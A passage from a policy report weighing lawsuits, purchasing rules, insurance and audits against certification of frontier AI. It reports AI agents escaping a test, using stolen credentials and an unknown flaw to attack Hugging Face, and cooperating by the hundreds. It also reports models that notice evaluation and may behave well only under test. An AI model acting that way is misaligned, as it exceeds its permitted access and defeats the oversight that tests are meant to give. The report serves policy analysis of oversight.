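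Congress may take up the question soon, because Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 and their leaders have called for AI legislation. Among the experts Stanton interviewed, Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation, while Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now be willing to work with Democrats on AI safety.

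## Whether liability, purchasing rules and insurance can stand in for certification of frontier AI

Liability, buyers and insurers each did part of a certifier's work in the earlier cases, but only under certain conditions. Lawsuits worked where injured people could trace the harm to a maker with enough money to pay. Buyers were effective where they knew how to test the product and others could read the results. Both worked better when engineers already understood how the product could fail. Frontier AI meets these conditions for some ordinary harms, such as bad medical advice, but almost none of them for a catastrophe.

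### Failures that are still unfamiliar

Rogers estimated that device types younger than about 30 years became less safe after the FDA lightened its strictest review. That threshold is imprecise, but frontier AI is far younger. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its failures have changed as its models have gained abilities. A chatbot that only writes text can give bad advice, while the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 used stolen credentials and found a previously unknown security flaw.

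Negligence law generally covers only harm that a careful firm could foresee, so it matters in court whether OpenAI should have expected the attack. California Attorney General Rob Bonta argues in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs for weeks and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

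A careful firm could probably have foreseen that an agent might escape from a test. It is less clear that anyone could have foreseen hundreds of agents cooperating. If OpenAI's own staff missed the signs, an insurer or a customer would have had little chance of seeing them.

### The suits against OpenAI

No federal law sets a safety standard for frontier models, so state governments have sued OpenAI mostly under older laws against deceiving consumers. Florida sued first, on 1 June 2026, bringing ten counts and seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General also wants the court to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable, which would put his assets at risk as well as the company's. The case moved to federal court, but a judge sent it back to state court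 in September, according to Dickerson's *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026).

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the complaints contain large identical passages because the states share lawyers. The states accuse OpenAI of misleading people about how safe ChatGPT is, especially for children, and some also cite its rogue agents. Texas sued the company and Altman the same month, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

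California's suit, filed on 16 November, centres on the Hugging Face attack. Bonta alleges deception and public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a whole community shares. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (quoted in Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

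| Who is suing | Filed in 2026 | Main legal theory | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 1 June | Deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability, public nuisance | Back in state court |
| Eight states, separately | 14 October | Consumer protection | Pending in state courts |
| Texas | October | Consumer protection | Pending in state court |
| California | 16 November | Unfair competition, public nuisance | Pending in state court |
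| Families and injured users | Various dates | Negligence and related claims | Pending, with a motion to dismiss in at least one |

Sources: PPC Land, Dickerson, Bernard and Hendrix, Law360 and Boone.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, has opened inquiries but has not sued. Axios first reported the agency's demands for documents in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026), and CBS News confirmed them in mid-October in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on the day the company was pitching its shares to investors, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

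### What a deception case can reach

These cases resemble those the Justice Department brought against health record vendors. A state does not have to prove that the model injured a particular person, but it must identify a misleading statement.

American law once let firms sell drugs without testing their safety. In 1937 a firm sold a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent without testing whether it was toxic, and more than 100 people died. Federal officials could seize the medicine only because the firm had called it an "elixir", which wrongly implied that it contained alcohol. The disaster led Congress to require safety review of new drugs before sale. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites it as one of several cases in which a country introduced outside checks only after many deaths.

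Lawsuits can also bring out information that a company did not volunteer. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Bonta's office served a subpoena on OpenAI in September. Bonta alleges that the company told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27. If he is right, a legal demand brought out about three times as many incidents as voluntary disclosure had.

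The penalties could be trivial or very large, depending on how the court counts violations. California seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and it has sued two OpenAI entities. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation per defendant, the total would be $400,000. California courts have sometimes counted the number of people deceived instead. By that method, if a million Californians relied on a misleading statement, the total would be $5 billion.

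Court orders to change the product may matter more than the penalties. Some of the October suits ask courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). A judge who granted that request would be certifying one company's models without technical staff or an agreed test.

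Settlements have the same limit. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child safety measures to settle nearly every state's claims over social media addiction. The measures did not bind its competitors, although Meta quickly urged them to adopt similar ones (Associated Press, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). A licensing rule would bind every developer from the start.

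### When a user is hurt

Private plaintiffs have to connect the model to an injury. In one respect this is easier with chatbots than with most products, because a saved conversation shows exactly what the product told the user. In one case, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule she followed to reduce the medicine that was keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). The transcript should show whether it did.

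A transcript is less decisive when someone else does the harm. A woman sued OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A developer could use the same defence if a terrorist used its model to help make a weapon. The defence would be stronger if the model were open and ran on the terrorist's own computer, because the developer could not have seen how it was used.

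Courts have not settled how far these claims can go. Three more negligence suits reached a San Francisco court in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reports that the families are still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

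The pressure seems to have had some effect on ordinary harms. OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, with stronger protections around suicide and sexual content. The threat of lawsuits, bad publicity and the company's own judgement could each explain this. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, reported in October that some of the protections did not work as intended.

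### A catastrophe larger than the company

Shavell's formula shows why this pressure weakens as the possible harm grows. Suppose a developer with $300 billion in assets can buy a precaution for $2 billion that cuts the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. Suppose too that the developer has a 50% chance of having to pay afterwards. These figures are invented. The developer's expected saving is

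0.5 × (1% − 0.5%) × $300 billion = $0.75 billion

while the expected harm that the precaution prevents is

(1% − 0.5%) × $1 trillion = $5 billion.

The precaution is worth two and a half times its cost, but a developer that considers only the risk of lawsuits will not buy it. Making payment certain would raise the developer's saving to $1.5 billion, which is still less than the precaution costs. With a 50% chance of paying, the precaution would be worth buying only if the developer had more than $800 billion to lose.

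Some companies have that much to lose. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) puts the market values of Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon in the low trillions. In the example, Alphabet's owners would have a reason to pay for the precaution, but the owners of a smaller rival with an equally dangerous model would not.

Suppose a chatbot's medical advice has a 10% chance of causing $2 billion of harm, and a $20 million precaution would cut that chance to 5%. The precaution would prevent $100 million of expected harm and save the developer an expected $50 million, so the developer would buy it. The $300 billion company could pay for the harm in full, and only the chance that victims will fail in court weakens its incentive.

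Trout finds reasons besides limited assets to expect too little care, and they apply even to a company rich enough to pay damages. Developers are racing for customers, and a firm that pays for safety research cannot keep all the benefit, because its rivals can use the results. An accident at one company could also damage the whole industry's reputation, so each company bears only part of the harm its carelessness could cause. Young firms and their founders also tend to be overconfident.

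### Federal proposals and the right to sue

Congress has not passed any of the several drafts that would change who can sue or enforce. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a House draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws on the development of AI models. In exchange, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and the biggest laboratories would be audited every six months. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

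Whether such a bar works as a compliance defence depends on its wording. The clause in the 1976 device law is broad enough to block many lawsuits by patients. The House draft would block state laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Negligence and consumer protection law apply to everyone and do not target AI, so most of the current suits could probably continue. A developer could still argue that a suit over how it tested a model targets development.

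The draft could indirectly weaken those suits. If a federal law suspended California's SB 53, developers could publish less about their safety practices, leaving states with fewer statements to challenge.

Senate negotiators have worked on a stronger version that would create a federal duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. It would also let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The draft is closer to premarket approval of medical devices, where the strictest review came with the strongest protection from lawsuits. The effect on injured people would depend on whether they could sue under the federal duty themselves.

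Other Democrats want to make suing easier. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that in October a House Democrat circulated a draft to help people harmed by AI systems recover damages from developers. Certification and liability need not be alternatives. After the November elections, EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the party was preparing bills on both company liability and independent testing.

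In the invented examples, a compliance defence that cut the developer's chance of paying from 50% to 10% would reduce what it saves by taking the medical precaution from $50 million to $10 million, so it would no longer spend $20 million on that precaution. The defence would not change its decision about the catastrophe, because it was already refusing to take that precaution. This suggests that protection from lawsuits does the most damage where the threat of lawsuits would otherwise lead developers to take precautions. Congress could require certification for catastrophic risks without giving developers any protection from lawsuits over ordinary injuries.

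Brundage and colleagues propose a different kind of protection, a safe harbour for researchers and auditors who test AI systems in good faith and follow established practice, which would remove a reason not to look for faults. They also expect audits to help a business that uses an AI model show in court that it took reasonable care. This would protect the business less than a compliance defence, since a judge or jury could still find it careless.

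### What buyers ask for

The US government can demand evidence as a customer even where it has no power to demand it as a regulator. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to test AI before using it for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety, and to monitor it afterwards. In December 2025 it told agencies that buy large language models to require truthfulness and ideological neutrality in their contracts and to obtain documents such as model cards. That same month, ONC proposed to stop requiring model cards for hospital software.

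These purchasing rules cover whether a model suits an agency's work, but not whether it could help a stranger attack a power grid. Brundage and colleagues propose making independent audits of developers a condition of public contracts, with the strictest requirements for health and defence. The more a company sells to the government, the stronger its incentive to comply would be.

Corporate buyers mostly ask for protection against their own losses. They commonly want an outside accountant's report on how the vendor secures customer data, and a promise to cover copyright claims. A bank has good reason to check whether a model leaks its records or makes mistakes with loans, but little reason to pay for a test of whether it helps amateurs make a pathogen, because the victims would mostly be other people.

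Evidence from November 2026 suggests that some skilled buyers care more about a model's price and performance than about where it comes from. The Republican chairmen of two House committees reported on American companies that use Chinese models with downloadable weights. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes the models' spread to low cost, easy customisation and performance close to the frontier. The examples are three companies with capable engineers: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. They used the models for work such as customer assistance, coding and taking inventory (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

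The chairmen also warn that the models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. If they are right, these buyers could test carefully and still miss the problem. However, the report, which the committees announced under the title *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), makes a case about national security and does not show that any of the three companies suffered harm.

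They draw a comparison with the Chinese telecoms firms Huawei and ZTE. In 2012 another House committee warned that the firms' equipment threatened American networks, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to spend billions of dollars to remove the equipment. The warning failed because the carriers saved money by ignoring it, while the risk fell on the whole country.

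Purchasing rules don't fully cover downloadable models. A company can take the weights from a public website without signing a contract, so no seller has to answer its questions. The chairmen found that much of this use is hard to track. They recommend keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, which would let the government restrict which models its suppliers use, even when the models are free.

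### Insurers are excluding AI

Large customers usually expect an AI developer to carry general liability and cyber insurance, according to Trout, so insurers could in principle refuse cover to careless developers. Trout wrote in late 2025 that brokers expected existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen by then, such as false answers and copyright claims. Insurers have since begun to exclude such losses.

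- Since January 2026 they have been able to use standard wording that removes generative AI from general liability policies, which cover injury and property damage (Recamara (2026), in *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies*).
- By August their interest in such exclusions was growing (Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*).
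- By November exclusions were also spreading through errors-and-omissions policies, which cover professional mistakes (Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*).

A think-tank report described in Rosanes (2026), *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, found that most insurers still have policies that do not mention AI. Insurers and customers can therefore dispute whether a loss is covered. American courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the customer's favour, so an insurer that wants to avoid AI losses has a reason to exclude them explicitly. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects that the wording of these exclusions may also cause disputes.

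When insurers exclude AI losses, a company bears those losses itself and so has more reason to be careful, but it also loses an outside party with a reason to inspect it. Insurers are at least excluding AI early, so a business that reads its policy in 2026 can find out that it isn't covered. New Zealand's insurers excluded leaking walls only after years of bad building, when owners had already relied on the cover.

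Catastrophes were already mostly uninsured. Trout notes that policies almost always exclude losses from war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and critical infrastructure failure, and that they cap the payment for any single claim.

Some insurers are trying to offer cover that depends on evidence. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company has proposed a standard for deciding which AI systems to insure. Brundage and colleagues think this could lead insurers to offer better terms to businesses that choose audited models, and that audits would supply the data insurers need to cover the developers themselves. Trout and one other of the roughly 40 people who worked on the audit proposal work for the company, so some advocates of this approach stand to gain from it.

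### Compulsory insurance

Trout proposed in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) that the law treat frontier AI developers somewhat like nuclear plant operators. The developer alone would be liable for a defined class of catastrophe, even without proof of carelessness, up to a legal cap. The cap would have to be well above what the developer could pay from its own assets, and the developer would have to insure against the liability.

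The size of the insurance market limits what such a rule can do. Trout estimates that no company has more than about $20 billion of combined liability and property cover, which is 2% of the loss in the invented example. An insurer covering the first $20 billion would expect to pay $100 million without the precaution and $50 million with it. Charging for the difference would raise the careless developer's premium by $50 million, far too little to persuade it to spend $2 billion on the precaution.

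An insurer's power to refuse cover would matter more than its prices. If a developer could not operate without insurance, an insurer could require it to take a precaution as a condition of cover. Compulsory insurance would then work as a licence from a private company. A government would still have to decide which insurers could grant it and what would happen to a developer that they all turned down.

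Trout's 2025 paper recommends requiring developers to insure against catastrophic risks only, not routine claims. The rule would encourage a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual (an insurer owned by the firms it covers). Competing insurers may cut their standards to win customers, whereas a single insurer for the whole industry would benefit from all the safety research it paid for. A developer could not satisfy the rule through an insurer that it alone owned.

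In a mutual insurer, each developer would share the cost of a rival's disaster and so have a reason to insist that the rival be careful. The members could also agree on undemanding standards, or set terms that keep new competitors out. A mutual with four or five members would be especially prone to this, and a regulator would need to watch it.

### Auditors that the developer does not control

Licensing, procurement and insurance would all need someone to inspect the developers. Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as an outside check of a developer's safety and security claims that gives the auditor secure access to private information. It would cover the company as well as its models, including the models that only its staff use. They describe four levels of assurance:

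- Level 1 relies heavily on information from the company and represents the best current practice. Their examples include METR's review of a report in which Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its models.
- Level 2 gives the auditor more private information and covers risks across the whole company. They recommend it as the next goal for the most advanced developers.
- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At level 4 an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

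Most outside testing falls well short of level 2. Brundage and colleagues reported that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. The few with more access worked under private contracts, and the developer could influence what they tested, when, and whether they published. Many evaluators also relied on developers' goodwill, and some on developers' funding. The laboratories that tested health record software worked under similar conditions, except that AI evaluators have no public authority to report to.

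The auditors' finances are a particular difficulty because they would have so few customers. Tech Times names four companies that the House draft would have audited. If one auditor had all four as clients and earned the same from each, losing one would cost it a quarter of its income. Brundage and colleagues point to Enron and Wirecard, where auditors failed to expose fraud at large clients. They want auditors to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs, and a public body to supervise them. They also call for other ways of paying auditors but do not settle on one.

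An audit of a model also goes out of date quickly, as a review of medical software does. Brundage and colleagues propose attaching conditions to each finding and cancelling it automatically when those conditions no longer hold. This would solve part of the problem, though a buyer would have to check that the finding was still valid.

When only some developers accept audits, the careful ones pay for them while the others release models sooner. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this problem but hope that buyers and insurers will reward audited companies enough to persuade the rest to accept audits, as shoppers' preference for tested goods once helped independent product laboratories. The evidence from corporate buyers of AI gives little reason to expect this soon.

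### Testing before the tests are good

Opponents can argue against requiring certification because current tests are weak. Brundage and colleagues report quality problems in the standard sets of test questions, some of which may have leaked into models' training data. Human testers' success in making a model misbehave depends on their skill. A certificate based on such tests could mislead people.

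In another hypothetical example, ten of every hundred new models have a dangerous fault and the tests catch half of them, so five faulty models reach the public instead of ten. If the certificate makes people so trusting that each faulty model does twice as much harm, the total harm is the same as it would be without the tests.

Models can make the problem worse by recognising when they are being tested. Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 described cases in which the model remarked that it seemed to be under evaluation. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would pass and then fail in use. In the example, if the tests caught only one faulty model in ten, nine would reach the public, and the same misplaced trust would nearly double the total harm. Hospital beds cannot recognise a test, and none of the earlier cases shows how to deal with a product that can.

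The opposite argument is that frontier AI is too new for lighter review. Rogers's results favour lighter review only for old, well-understood devices, and an early test of a new kind of model may reveal a danger that nobody had thought to look for. Brundage and colleagues report that government testers in Britain and the United States have found safety problems that developers fixed before release. Neither government certified those models. The benefit came from testers having access and time, which a law could guarantee even if no one yet knew where to set a pass mark.

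An outside auditor with access to training records and logs of everyday use inside the company can also compare them with test results to catch a model that behaves differently under test. METR relied on such records after the Hugging Face attack. It could not have learned about the agents' message board from a pass mark on a published set of questions.
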